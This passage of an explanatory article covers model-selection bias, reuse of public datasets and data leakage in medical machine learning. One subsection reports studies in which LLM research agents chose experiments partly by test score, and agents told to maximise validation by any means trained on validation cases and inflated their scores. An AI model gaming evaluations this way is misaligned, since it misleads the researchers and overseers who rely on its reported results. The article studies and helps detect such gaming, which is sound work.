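Mendelson and colleagues found no true overfitting. The winning pipeline's accuracy in the second group kept rising as the pool grew, though more and more slowly. This is compatible with Cawley and Talbot's result, because their optimiser could adjust a separate setting for every feature. Mendelson and colleagues used a fixed list of sensible pipelines, none of which could adapt very far to the noise in the scores.

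The highest apparent accuracies for prognosis came from the smallest samples. Larger samples improved the chosen pipeline's true accuracy, but they reduced the bias by more, so the reported figure fell. The same happened for detection, though only among small samples. Selecting the best pipeline can thus make reported accuracy fall rather than rise as samples grow, even if every team analyses its data competently and reports its best result honestly. Mendelson and colleagues also found signs of this reversal in published results.

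The experiment simplifies how the field works. The pipelines were fairly simple and used one type of scan, and real teams do not try 264 pipelines and mechanically pick the best. Mendelson and colleagues call their results indicative rather than exact. But hundreds of Alzheimer's pipelines had already been published, so 264 is not too many to represent the field as a whole.

### What counts as trying another model

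A team may believe that it tried only one model because it used one algorithm throughout. For the best-of-*k* calculation, a new candidate is any change that could alter the score, if the team would have kept the change because the score went up. This includes:

- choosing different features, brain regions or time windows
- changing the filters, the treatment of missing values or the rule for discarding bad recordings
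- excluding patients, for example those with a second diagnosis
- changing the random seed, the number that determines how the software shuffles the data and initialises the model
- redefining the outcome, for example counting dementia within three years instead of two.

With two options at each of five steps, a researcher can already build 32 different pipelines. Sauer (2025) argues in *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods* that preprocessing choices are pipeline settings just as much as the algorithm's settings are, but that researchers seldom treat them that way.

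The same choice is harmless if it doesn't depend on the results. Hosseini, Powell and colleagues (2020), in *I tried a bunch of things*, give an example from their own work with EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Before seeing any accuracy figures, they decided to include trials in which participants had answered wrongly, so the decision could not have inflated their results. The harmful version, which they call "over-hyping", is adjusting an analysis after seeing how well it does on the same data.

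Their experiments used real EEG data from 24 people with the labels shuffled, so there was nothing to classify. In the first, they tried 40 versions of a classifier on 12 people and applied the best one to the other 12. Over 1,000 repetitions, the chosen version's AUC averaged 0.516 on the people used to choose it and 0.500 on the others. This bias is small, partly because each score was an average over many time points and people. The best-of-*k* formula, applied to the spread of scores that Hosseini and colleagues report, gives a bias of 0.03 for 40 independent versions. A correlation of about 0.7 between the versions' scores would reduce this to the observed 0.016.

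A small bias can still produce a false discovery. In one run, chosen as an illustration, the winning classifier appeared to detect what participants had seen long after it had left the screen. In real data, researchers might take this as a sign of working memory. By a standard test, the result was significant in the participants used to choose the classifier but not in the others.

In their second experiment, Hosseini and colleagues ran a longer search 16 times. Each time, a program tried ten random ways of weighting 64 frequency bands, kept the best, altered it slightly in ten new ways and repeated this for 400 rounds, using cross-validation to compare the weightings. All 16 final results were significantly better than chance on the data used for the search, but only one was on data the search had not used, about as many as a 5% significance level should produce by accident.

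### Nested cross-validation step by step

An automatic search doesn't have to produce a biased estimate, because nested cross-validation can repeat the whole search inside each training part. With 60 patients and 20 candidate pipelines, the procedure could go as follows:

1. Split the patients into five outer folds of 12.
2. Set the first fold aside. Split the other 48 patients into five inner folds and cross-validate all 20 pipelines on them.
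3. Take the pipeline with the best inner score, train it on all 48 patients and predict the diagnoses of the 12 who were set aside.
4. Do the same for the other four outer folds, starting the search afresh each time. Different pipelines may win.
5. Calculate the accuracy over all 60 predictions and report that.
6. To obtain a model for actual use, run the search once more on all 60 patients and train the winner on all of them.

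The winners' inner scores are still too high, but they aren't reported as the accuracy. If all 20 pipelines have a true accuracy of 70%, the nested estimate averages about 70%, because each winner is tested on 12 patients whose data weren't used to choose it. The estimate may be slightly lower because each winner trains on only 48 patients. The six steps also take more computing time, since they involve training about 600 models, compared with about 100 for ordinary cross-validation of the same pipelines.

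*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces nested cross-validation to the statistician Mervyn Stone, who called it "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice". When Varma and Simon tested the shrunken-centroids classifier on noise, where its true accuracy was 50%, ordinary cross-validation gave an average accuracy of 62.2% and nested cross-validation gave 45.8%. In their simulations where ten genes differed between the groups, a tuned support vector machine had a true accuracy of 68.0% and a nested estimate of 64.7%.

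Both nested estimates are a few points too low, probably because each outer fold contained a single sample. Austin, Pe'er and Korem described this defect of leave-one-out, in which the training set always contains slightly more of the opposite class. Larger outer folds with the same balance of classes as the whole sample would avoid it. Varma and Simon attribute the low estimates to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that can't be the reason on pure noise, where more training data doesn't help.

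The nested estimate describes the search procedure as a whole. Mendelson and colleagues say that it shows how well we can predict, but perhaps not the best way to predict. If three different brain regions perform best across five outer folds, the accuracy estimate may be unbiased and still reveal little about which region matters. Nesting also doesn't reduce chance error, so the estimate from 60 patients is still uncertain by at least 12 percentage points either way.

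If a team fixes one pipeline in advance, ordinary cross-validation has no selection bias to remove. The bias may also be negligible when only a few stable models compete, according to *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a paper on models that predict the properties of chemicals from their structure. Small training sets make cross-validation pessimistic, which can cancel the selection bias at the right fold size, but the paper warns against relying on this because the right size varies with the dataset and the search.

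### Human choices outside the loop

Nested cross-validation only covers choices that the program makes. Suppose the team runs the six steps, gets 68%, and decides to exclude patients who take a certain drug. It reruns everything and gets 66%, then tries a different filter and gets 74%. Each estimate came from a correct nested procedure, but if the team reports the 74%, it has picked the best of three noisy scores, and the best-of-*k* calculation applies again. With five such attempts, if the models are equally good and their scores are correlated at 0.75, the reported accuracy should be about three points too high.

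Hosseini and colleagues warn against rerunning the procedure with different options after seeing the results, and against picking the best outer folds. Readers can rarely tell whether this has happened, because the methods section describes the final analysis, which may be flawless, and usually leaves out earlier attempts. In an informal survey of brain-data studies, Hosseini and colleagues seldom found any documented safeguard.

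A team can protect itself by putting some of its data in a "lock box", which nobody opens until every decision is final. It then tests the finished pipeline on these data once and publishes the result. If the result is disappointing and the team wants to continue, it needs new data for the next lock box, because reshuffling the old data would mix in patients who have already influenced its decisions. Lock boxes suit analyses that people adjust by hand. If a program can repeat the search, the team can use nested cross-validation instead. In a small study, however, a lock box holds too few patients to measure accuracy precisely. With 12 of the 60 patients in it, the estimate would have a standard error of 13 percentage points.

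A team that already knows what analysis it wants can publicly register the complete plan before starting and use all the data for the estimate. It can also develop the analysis "blind". For example, it can scramble the diagnoses, add an artificial signal to some recordings, tune the pipeline to find that signal, and restore the real diagnoses only once the tuning is finished. Physicists adopted blind analysis after several false discoveries. It prevents the team from choosing a pipeline that scored well on the real diagnoses by chance, but if the artificial signal doesn't resemble the real one, the pipeline will be tuned for the wrong task.

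### AI agents that run the experiments

Agents based on large language models can now write the code for an experiment, run it, check the score and decide what to try next, hundreds of times. This makes a large *k* easy to reach. Whether it inflates the results depends on which scores the agent uses and how many cases those scores are computed from.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose which of their experiments to write up. For each project they collected five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score, and had the system choose again. A system that ignored the test scores would have chosen as before. After the reversal,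 the share of projects in which the system picked the candidate with the best validation score fell from 78.5% to 43.5% for Agent Laboratory and from 82.0% to 31.5% for The AI Scientist v2.

Both systems were therefore choosing partly by test score, so a paper that reports this score reports the best of several. The experiment doesn't measure how large the inflation would be. With the 10,000 test cases that Luo and colleagues used, it would be tiny, since the standard error is at most half a percentage point, but with 60 patients it would be much larger. They also found that an automated auditor that read only the papers detected methodological flaws with 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing, and reached 74% when it could also read the logs and code.

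By contrast, Bertran and colleagues found no overfitting when they let agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus model improve classifiers and other models on eight datasets, for up to several hundred rounds each. The agents had access to their scores on a validation set but not on a second, hidden set, and scores on the two sets stayed close throughout.

Their explanation is that good strategies are simple. They had another model compress each successful strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (roughly, words or pieces of words), then gave the prompt to a fresh agent that had the training data but no access to the validation set. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A prompt this short can't carry much information about the quirks of particular validation examples.

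The size of the validation sets probably matters just as much, because even the smallest classification set had 5,000 cases. If 300 pipelines all had a true accuracy of 70% and their scores had a pairwise correlation of 0.75, the best would score only about one point too high on 5,000 cases, but more than eight points too high on 60 patients.

A mathematical guarantee in the same paper depends on size in the same way. In some runs the agents learned only whether each new model had beaten the previous best, which limits how much they can find out about the validation set. If *N* is the number of different yes-or-no records that could have led to the current model, then with probability 1 − *δ* the gap between its measured and true accuracy is at most

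√(ln(2*N*/*δ*) / (2*n*)).

Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 attempts and seven improvements, which makes *N* about 14 million for the last improvement. With *n* = 5,000 and their choice of *δ*, the gap is at most 4.7 points. With 60 patients, the same formula gives a limit of 43 points, which is too loose to be of much use. Agents restricted to yes-or-no feedback did at least as well on the hidden data as agents that saw full scores.

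The result also depended on what the agents could access. In a separate test, Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the validation cases and told them to maximise validation performance by any means. For several tasks, the researchers also made memorising more rewarding by shrinking the validation set or adding wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the hidden one, often because the agents had trained on the validation cases. When a fresh agent tried to reproduce these models from a short description, the advantage disappeared. Using failure to reproduce the score as a test for inflation flagged all 38 inflated checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

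Developers can build the separation into the system instead of relying on the agent to maintain it. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a research system in which the agents never see the labels used for scoring and never calculate their own scores. One set of data guides the search, a second is used only to choose the final model after the search ends, and neither the agents nor the program that directs them receives the test scores. The chosen model's score on the second set is still somewhat too high because it is the best of several, so the test score is the one to report.

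## Repeated use of the same public datasets

A field can overfit a public dataset even if every team works carefully and leaves its test data unused until its pipeline is final. Other teams have already published scores on the same patients, so anyone who reads those papers before designing a new study has in effect seen some of the results. Holding back test data from such a dataset therefore protects against overfitting less than it seems to.

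### How careful teams can overfit together

Mendelson and colleagues compared 264 pipelines on ADNI, a public collection of brain scans. Suppose ten teams each test one pipeline on ADNI, and the most accurate one measures only the temporal lobes. Its lead is partly real and partly luck. Ten more teams read the paper and each test a different variant that still measures only the temporal lobes, and the best variant becomes the next starting point. After several rounds, the favoured pipeline is fitted to the peculiarities of the people who happened to join ADNI as well as to the disease.

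No team in this example tried more than one pipeline or hid a result. Nested cross-validation would not have helped, because the choice of the temporal lobes came from another team's paper rather than from the program being validated. Registering the analysis plan in advance would not have helped either, because the plan was already influenced by earlier scores on the same patients.

Two things weaken the effect in practice. First, ADNI has no single fixed test set, so teams select different participants and split them differently, and a pipeline that scored well by chance on one subset may score worse on another. The subsets overlap, however, and new splits of the same people can't remove the chance effects of who took part. Second, much of what a field learns from a shared dataset is true, even if some of it is luck. Mendelson and colleagues' winning pipelines, for example, did get better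 as the pool grew.

### What the theory says

In adaptive data analysis, the analyst's next step depends on earlier results from the same data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, began the formal study of how much harm this can do. They were particularly worried about open data, where many studies that depend on one another use the same dataset.

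Suppose researchers measure the accuracy of *t* models on the same *n* patients. If they fixed all the models in advance, then with high probability every measured accuracy is within a constant multiple of

√(log *t* / *n*)

of the true one, as *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) states. The logarithm grows so slowly that going from 100 models to 10,000 raises this limit by only 41%.

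If each model may depend on the scores of the earlier ones, the worst-case error grows like

√(*t* / *n*).

If researchers split *n* patients into *t* equal groups and test each model on a fresh group, each group has *n*/*t* patients and the measured accuracy has an error of roughly 1/√(*n*/*t*) = √(*t*/*n*). Dwork and colleagues point out that reusing all *n* patients for every test also requires, in the worst case, a sample that grows in proportion to the number of tests.

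A strategy that requires no medical knowledge comes close to this worst case. An analyst makes up *t* random lists of diagnoses for the test patients and asks for the accuracy of each. The analyst flips every diagnosis in the lists that score below 50%, so that all the lists are slightly better than chance on these patients, and then takes a majority vote for each patient. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes how Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt used such a "boosting attack" to expose the weakness of public leaderboards. The table gives the expected accuracy of the vote, and of the best single list, when half the patients have the disease.

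| Random lists scored | 60 patients: best list | 60 patients: vote | 5,000 patients: best list | 5,000 patients: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62% | 67% | 51% | 52% |
| 100 | 66% | 85% | 52% | 54% |
| 500 | 70% | 99% | 52% | 60% |

Every entry would be 50% on new patients. A longer search improves the best list only a little, but the vote keeps improving because each score adds some information about these particular patients' diagnoses. With 60 patients, 500 scores are enough to reveal nearly all the diagnoses.

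Reusing a test set can inflate accuracy even when nobody cheats. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst following a common routine. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 random numbers as features and a random label. The analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, chose the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set, and combined their votes to classify each case. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the test set but 50% on fresh data. With so many test cases, the standard error is half a percentage point, so the usual confidence interval would have been far above the true accuracy. The test set's size did not prevent this error because the routine consulted the set once for every feature, making the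 number of queries, *t*, as large as the number of test cases, *n*.

Both formulas give upper limits on how much accuracy can be overestimated, leaving out constant factors. According to them, the danger falls as the dataset grows, and reuse is safe while the number of adaptive uses is tiny compared with the number of patients. They can't be used to predict how much a real field will overestimate accuracy. For 100 adaptive uses of a dataset of 300 patients, √(*t*/*n*) is 0.58, or 58 percentage points, which is too large to rule out serious overestimation. Real researchers aren't trying to extract the labels from the scores, and their actual error could be anywhere below the limit.

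### Kaggle and ImageNet

Competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning website, make it possible to measure how much analysts overfit to a reused test set in practice. During a competition, teams submit predictions and see their scores on one part of the test data, the public set. The final ranking uses a second part, the private set, on which teams have not seen their scores. A team that has fitted its choices to noise in the public set should do worse on the private one.

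Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing datasets leads to overfitting, and individual cases support them. In a 2014 competition to detect Higgs bosons in simulated physics data, the team that led the public ranking finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

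Such cases turned out not to be typical. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared public and private results in 120 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The finding held across different kinds of data, models and performance measures. Hardt co-wrote both this study and the theoretical papers that had predicted trouble in the worst case.

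One possible explanation comes from *The Ladder* (2015), in which Blum and Hardt proposed a safer kind of leaderboard. If analysts use the test set only to check whether their latest model scores well above their previous best, they learn very little about individual test cases. The many scores between these improvements hardly influence their decisions, so the effective number of adaptive uses is much smaller than the number of submissions.

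Researchers had compared their models for years on the same 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, and a one-point advantage on the old images usually corresponded to more than one point on the new ones. Fitting noise should have had the opposite effect, with the recent models losing the most accuracy because they had benefited from the most reuse.

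The cause of the drop is disputed. Recht and colleagues thought their new images were slightly harder, despite their efforts to match the originals. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching. Recht's team had selected images by how often human annotators agreed with the label, and noise in the estimates of that agreement made the images look easier than they were. Correcting for this reduced the average drop from about 12 points to about 4. Neither explanation involves reuse of the old images, and the stable ranking makes reuse unlikely to explain most of the drop.

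### Whether this carries over to a few hundred patients

The reassuring results from Kaggle and ImageNet depend on conditions that many biomedical datasets do not meet, such as large test sets. An accuracy of 75% measured on 50,000 images has a standard error of 0.2 points. For the 365 people in Mendelson and colleagues' prognosis task, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so chance can inflate the best reported result far more. Small test sets may also explain the exceptions on Kaggle, as Roelofs and colleagues suggested. A reviewer, in comments published by NeurIPS (2019), asked them to plot overfitting against test-set size and recommend a minimum size.

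*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that a reused test set is harder to overfit when there are many classes. Most diagnostic studies have only two, so knowing that a prediction is wrong reveals the correct label, whereas a misclassified photograph from a dataset with 1,000 classes could still belong to any of 999 others.

The size of the real differences between models also matters. ImageNet models improved so much over the years that chance could hardly change their ranking. In the prognosis task, most of the apparent difference between the best and worst pipelines was due to chance, so researchers who followed the highest score would often have been misled.

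Organisers of Kaggle competitions withhold the test labels, but a typical public medical dataset includes all the diagnoses, so anyone who downloads it can test any number of models against them. It also has no private test set that would reveal an inflated score. The lack of visible overfitting on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred.

Slower feedback may partly offset this. A Kaggle competitor gets a score within minutes, whereas a team that relies on other people's papers may wait a year for each round of feedback. The delay limits how far a field can adapt to a dataset through publications alone, but not what each team does on its own computers.

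Medical competitions on Kaggle are the closest comparison. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, examined eight of them. They compared how much a model's score typically changed between the public and private sets with how far the winner was ahead of the model at the edge of the top 10%. The change between sets was often larger than the winner's lead. In those cases, many of the differences between top models were too small for the test data to measure. This is evidence that the rankings were noisy, which is a weaker finding than that the scores were greatly inflated, but noisy rankings can lead researchers to adopt methods that ranked well by chance.

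The Kaggle and ImageNet results are therefore weak evidence that reuse is harmless in datasets of a few hundred patients, but they don't prove that it is harmful either. To measure how much reuse has inflated the published accuracies for a dataset like ADNI, researchers would have to test the published models on new patients recruited in the same way, as Recht and colleagues tested ImageNet models on new photographs.

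### Many papers about few patients

Some fields depend on shared data much more heavily than Alzheimer's imaging does. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 169 studies that had applied machine learning to chronic kidney disease since 2021. Sixty used the same table of 400 cases from a University of California, Irvine repository, or a copy of that table. Another ten used other public benchmarks. All 70 classified people by whether they already had the disease, although researchers in this field often describe their task as prediction. The 46 studies that clearly involved forecasting all used other data.

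Sixty papers that use the same table of 400 people don't independently confirm one another. If those people happen to be unusually easy to classify, all sixty accuracies will be too high, and averaging them won't help. Adding up the papers' sample sizes gives 24,000 patients, but for this kind of chance error the effective sample size is still 400.

Several of the kidney studies report accuracies at or near 100%. Suleiman and colleagues decline to call these figures inflated without direct statistical proof and treat them as applying only to the benchmark. Luck in choosing among models is a poor explanation, because even the best of 60 independent pipelines with a true accuracy of 95% should score only about 97.5% on 400 people. A more likely reason is that doctors use many of the predictors, such as blood creatinine, to diagnose the disease. The models may then be accurate for people like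 those in the dataset but of little use for finding the disease early.

Diabetes research has a standard dataset of 768 records of Pima women in Arizona. A 1988 paper reported 76% accuracy on it. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) cites a review reporting that 71% of the diabetes prediction studies published between 2018 and 2023 trained their models on this dataset. With 768 records, an accuracy of 76% has a standard error of 1.5 points, so a new method that scores one point higher than an old one may be no better. Comparing both methods on the same records reduces that uncertainty, but it doesn't remove the effect of decades of choices based on those records.

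Researchers still use the Pima records. *A Reproducible Log-Driven AutoML Framework for Interpretable Pipeline Optimization* (2026) describes a system for building models automatically and tests it on the Pima records and a stroke dataset from Kaggle. *Generalizable Diabetes Risk Stratification via Hybrid Machine Learning Models* (2025) trains a model on 100,000 records from Kaggle and uses the Pima records for external validation. This can be a fair test if nobody adjusted the model to the Pima data, but the result describes one group of women from several decades ago.

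### Data of unknown origin

The ADNI and Pima data come from known groups of people, but nobody could establish who the people were in two popular Kaggle tables, one on stroke and one on diabetes. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) checked the tables' documentation against nine items on data origin from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models. Neither table met any of the nine, according to QUT (2026), the university where several of the researchers work. Nothing explained when, where, why or how the data were collected.

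Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that the datasets contained thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values, which is unusual for real medical records. Papers that did name a source for the stroke data disagreed. Some named clinics in Bangladesh, and another named electronic health records from the consulting firm McKinsey.

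Gibson and colleagues found 125 studies that had built prediction models on one of the two tables. Three of the models showed evidence of clinical use, and a medical device patent cited one. The studies were cited in 86 review articles. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations. By July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the articles.

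If the records are invented, they don't describe a real population of patients, so the model has no true accuracy to estimate. Adding records or keeping a test set from the same table perfectly hidden would therefore not help, as it would with overfitting. Gibson and colleagues showed that nobody can verify that the data are real, not that anyone made them up, but that is enough reason not to use the data for a model meant to guide treatment.

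Heavy use can make such data look respectable. When Gibson and his supervisor, Adrian Barnett, questioned one paper, its corresponding author cited 25 other articles that had used the same dataset. The journal later retracted the paper. Barnett told Retraction Watch that review articles have a "laundering effect", because few readers check the original studies. A Kaggle spokesperson said that synthetic data are legitimate on the site but that the datasets are meant for benchmarking and development, not as primary evidence for medical decisions.

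### Hidden test sets

The organisers of a benchmark can limit overfitting by withholding the test diagnoses and scoring submissions themselves. The depression competition that supplied Flint and colleagues with their brain scans worked this way. Teams then can't train or tune on the test patients directly, but they can still learn about the diagnoses from their scores, as the boosting attack demonstrates. Organisers therefore also need to limit the number of submissions or keep a final test set that they use only once.

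Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism limits how much teams learn from each leaderboard score. When a team submits a new model, the leaderboard shows its score only if the model is significantly better than the team's previous best. Otherwise it shows the previous best score again. This keeps teams from pursuing improvements in the third decimal place. *The Ladder* suggests that the same mechanism could track scientific progress on important public datasets.

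A leaderboard that reports only statistically significant improvements would work less well with small test sets. Suppose a new model and the previous best disagree on 6 of 60 test patients. By a standard significance test, the new model would have to be right about all six for the leaderboard to report an improvement. If it were right about five, the measured accuracy would rise by nearly 7 points, but the team would get no feedback. The ranking would rarely change, and that would be the main reason it was protected from overfitting.

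### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed another method in 2015, called Thresholdout, which lets analysts consult the same test set, or holdout, many times. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can reach the test data only through the algorithm. For each model, Thresholdout works as follows:

1. It calculates the model's accuracy on the training set and on the test set.
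2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, with some random noise added, it returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the test accuracy with random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group so that no single person's record changes the output much. Because analysts can't detect the influence of individual test patients, they can't fit a model to them. The budget shrinks only when an analyst overfits, so a careful analyst can ask a very large number of questions. In theory, that number can grow exponentially with the size of the test set.

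Dwork and colleagues repeated their random-number simulation with the analyst using Thresholdout. The overfitting disappeared, and the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 percentage points of the true 50%. In a second simulation, 20 of the 10,000 features carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier, so the method had not simply blocked all discoveries.

Thresholdout needs large test sets, and both simulations used 10,000 cases. Under the paper's main theorem, a 95% guarantee that 100 answers are all within 10 points of the truth requires about 1.4 million test cases, even with the smallest possible budget. This requirement is very conservative, and Dwork and colleagues used weaker settings in their simulations because they did not intend the theoretical values for direct use. But no settings would make 60 patients enough. If a model's training score and true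 accuracy are both 70%, its score on a test set that small will differ from 70% by more than 4 points about half the time through chance alone. These chance differences would soon use up the budget, and the team would have to recruit new patients to continue.

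## Leakage between training and test data

Leakage can inflate accuracy even when the test set is large, new and used only once. Unlike model-selection bias, it doesn't require many attempts, so a worthless model can look almost perfect on its first test.

### What counts as leakage

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target (here, the diagnosis) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Which information is legitimate depends on how people will use the model. A diagnostic tool can legitimately use whatever a doctor would know about a new patient when the tool makes its prediction. That includes a blood test from the first appointment, but not a prescription written after the diagnosis or anything learned from the test patients' diagnoses.

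Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage more broadly as a relationship between predictors and outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data and does not exist in the population those researchers make claims about. They distinguish eight types.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | A team reports accuracy on the patients it trained on |
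| Preprocessing on training and test data together | A team fills in missing values or adds synthetic cases before splitting |
| Feature selection on training and test data together | A team picks genes using every patient's diagnosis |
| Duplicates | The same record appears in both sets |
| Illegitimate predictors | A model uses blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure |
| Temporal leakage | A model trains on later patients and predicts earlier ones |
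| Dependence between training and test data | Tissue images from one patient appear in both sets |
| Sampling bias in the test set | An autism study leaves out borderline cases |

The autism example is leakage only in a loose sense, because the model need not receive any information about the test patients. The test is too easy because it leaves out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose. Kapoor and Narayanan count this as leakage because it also leads to overestimates. But the measured accuracy may be correct for people like those in the test, so the problem is a difference between populations, which calls for external validation.

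In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields, based on 22 papers that had documented errors. The online version of their survey, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed 648 papers in 30 fields as of May 2024. They regard their count as a lower bound because most reviewers read only the papers and did not check the code. The count does not measure how common leakage is, because the survey includes only reviews that found errors, and a single review of legal studies accounts for 156 of the 648 papers. The reviews of medical research differ widely, with one finding problems in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers and another in 21 of 24 medical papers.

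### Choosing features on all the data

The best-known case comes from cancer research around 2000, when laboratories could measure thousands of genes but had fewer than a hundred tissue samples. Researchers used all the samples to pick a few genes that separated the groups well, then cross-validated a classifier that used only those genes. The samples held out during cross-validation had therefore already influenced the choice of genes.

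Choosing measurements on the full dataset before cross-validation can make pure noise look predictive, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a team has 30 patients, 30 controls and 6,000 measurements that are all random noise. Each measurement's true correlation with the diagnosis is zero, but in a sample of 60 the observed correlation will typically be off by 0.13. Among 6,000 measurements, the strongest correlation will be almost 0.5 by chance. If the team keeps the ten strongest and adds them up, reversing the sign of any that correlate negatively, the total will put about 90% of these 60 people in the right group. Cross-validating the ten-measurement classifier won't expose the mistake, because the team also used the held-out people to choose the measurements. The classifier will classify only about half of new people correctly. Repeating the selection inside each training part, as in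 nested cross-validation, brings the estimate back to about 50%.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured the effect on two real datasets. The first had 2,000 genes from 62 samples of colon tissue, 40 of them tumours. When they selected genes using all the samples, a simple linear classifier with three genes had an error rate of 6.5%. When they repeated the selection using only the training part of each split, the error rate was about 15%. In the second dataset, which had 7,129 genes from 72 patients with one of two types of leukaemia, the same change raised the error rate from zero to about 5%. The bias was smaller because the two types are easier to tell apart.

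Setting aside a test set does not help if the genes have already been selected using all the samples. An earlier team chose three genes using all the colon samples, then randomly split the samples into training and test sets. Ambroise and McLachlan consider the team's average test error of 10.7% too low for the same reason.

When they also removed six colon samples whose diagnoses were in doubt, the estimated bias almost vanished. Removing samples is not a remedy because, as they point out, a team that deletes every sample that is hard to classify should get an error close to zero whichever genes it uses.

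The practice continued after the warning. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques*, a later study of gene-based cancer classifiers, cites nine publications with the same bias. More recently, a journal retracted a paper that had reported 91% accuracy in recognising suicidal young people from brain scans because, as Sasse and colleagues explain, its feature selection was prone to leakage. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024) gives a less obvious example of the mistake, in which a team first tests which brain networks differ between two groups in the whole dataset and then builds a predictive model from those networks.

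Features can also leak when an analyst calculates them from the diagnoses. Target encoding replaces a category, such as the patient's clinic, with the share of people in that category who have the disease. If the analyst calculates the share from all the data, it includes the test patient's own diagnosis. In a category of two people, that diagnosis makes up half of the encoded value. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, added a random category to eight datasets and encoded it this way. The random category raised the AUC by 0.0587 with about two people per category, 0.0287 with five, and 0.0061 with fifty.

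### One patient on both sides of the split

A brain scan is a stack of two-dimensional slices, and many studies classify slices instead of people. If the analyst splits the slices at random, slices from one person end up in both the training and the test set. These slices look very similar and have the same diagnosis, so a classifier can label the test slices correctly by matching them to that person's training slices, without learning anything about the disease.

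Randomly splitting scan slices makes it almost unavoidable that some patients will have slices in both the training and test sets. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a public collection of brain-tumour scans with 3,064 slices from 233 patients, or about 13 per patient. If 80% of the slices go into training, the chance that a test slice from a patient with 13 slices has none of the other 12 in training is 0.2¹², or about one in 240 million. Patients with only a few slices sometimes have none in training. The paper also examined a widely shared dataset built partly from this collection. Of the 201 test images it could trace to their original patients, 95.5% had another slice from the same patient in the training set.

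Removing duplicate images does not eliminate leakage. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) found no exact duplicates in the original collection, but slices from the same patient still shared anatomy and tumour shape.

According to *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026), Yağış and colleagues found that splitting slices at random between training and test sets inflated accuracy for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease by 29% to 55% across four datasets. Bussola and colleagues found inflation of up to 41% when small tiles cut from one person's tissue images appeared in both sets.

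### Synthetic patients, later information and other hospitals

Datasets often contain far fewer patients than controls. Some analysts balance the groups by oversampling, which means copying the rarer cases. A variant called SMOTE creates synthetic cases by blending a real case with similar ones. Suppose 20 of 100 people have the disease and the analyst enters each of them four times. If the analyst then splits the data into five folds, the chance that a patient's test record has a copy in the training set is over 99%. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared the two methods on 777 datasets with unequal classes and found that SMOTE inflated the AUC as much as copying did. Oversampling avoids this leakage only if it is done after the split, on the training data alone.

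Predictors recorded after the diagnosis are harder to deal with, because no way of splitting the data removes them. In health records, the diagnosis may leave traces in billing codes, procedures and prescriptions. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, demonstrates the problem with simulated data on 40 people with three measurements each, keeping each person's measurements in the same fold. The AUC was 0.54 with predictors that were mostly noise. Adding a predictor calculated from each person's own outcomes raised it to 0.92 with the same folds. Kapoor and Narayanan do not subdivide this type of leakage, because judging each predictor requires knowledge of the disease.

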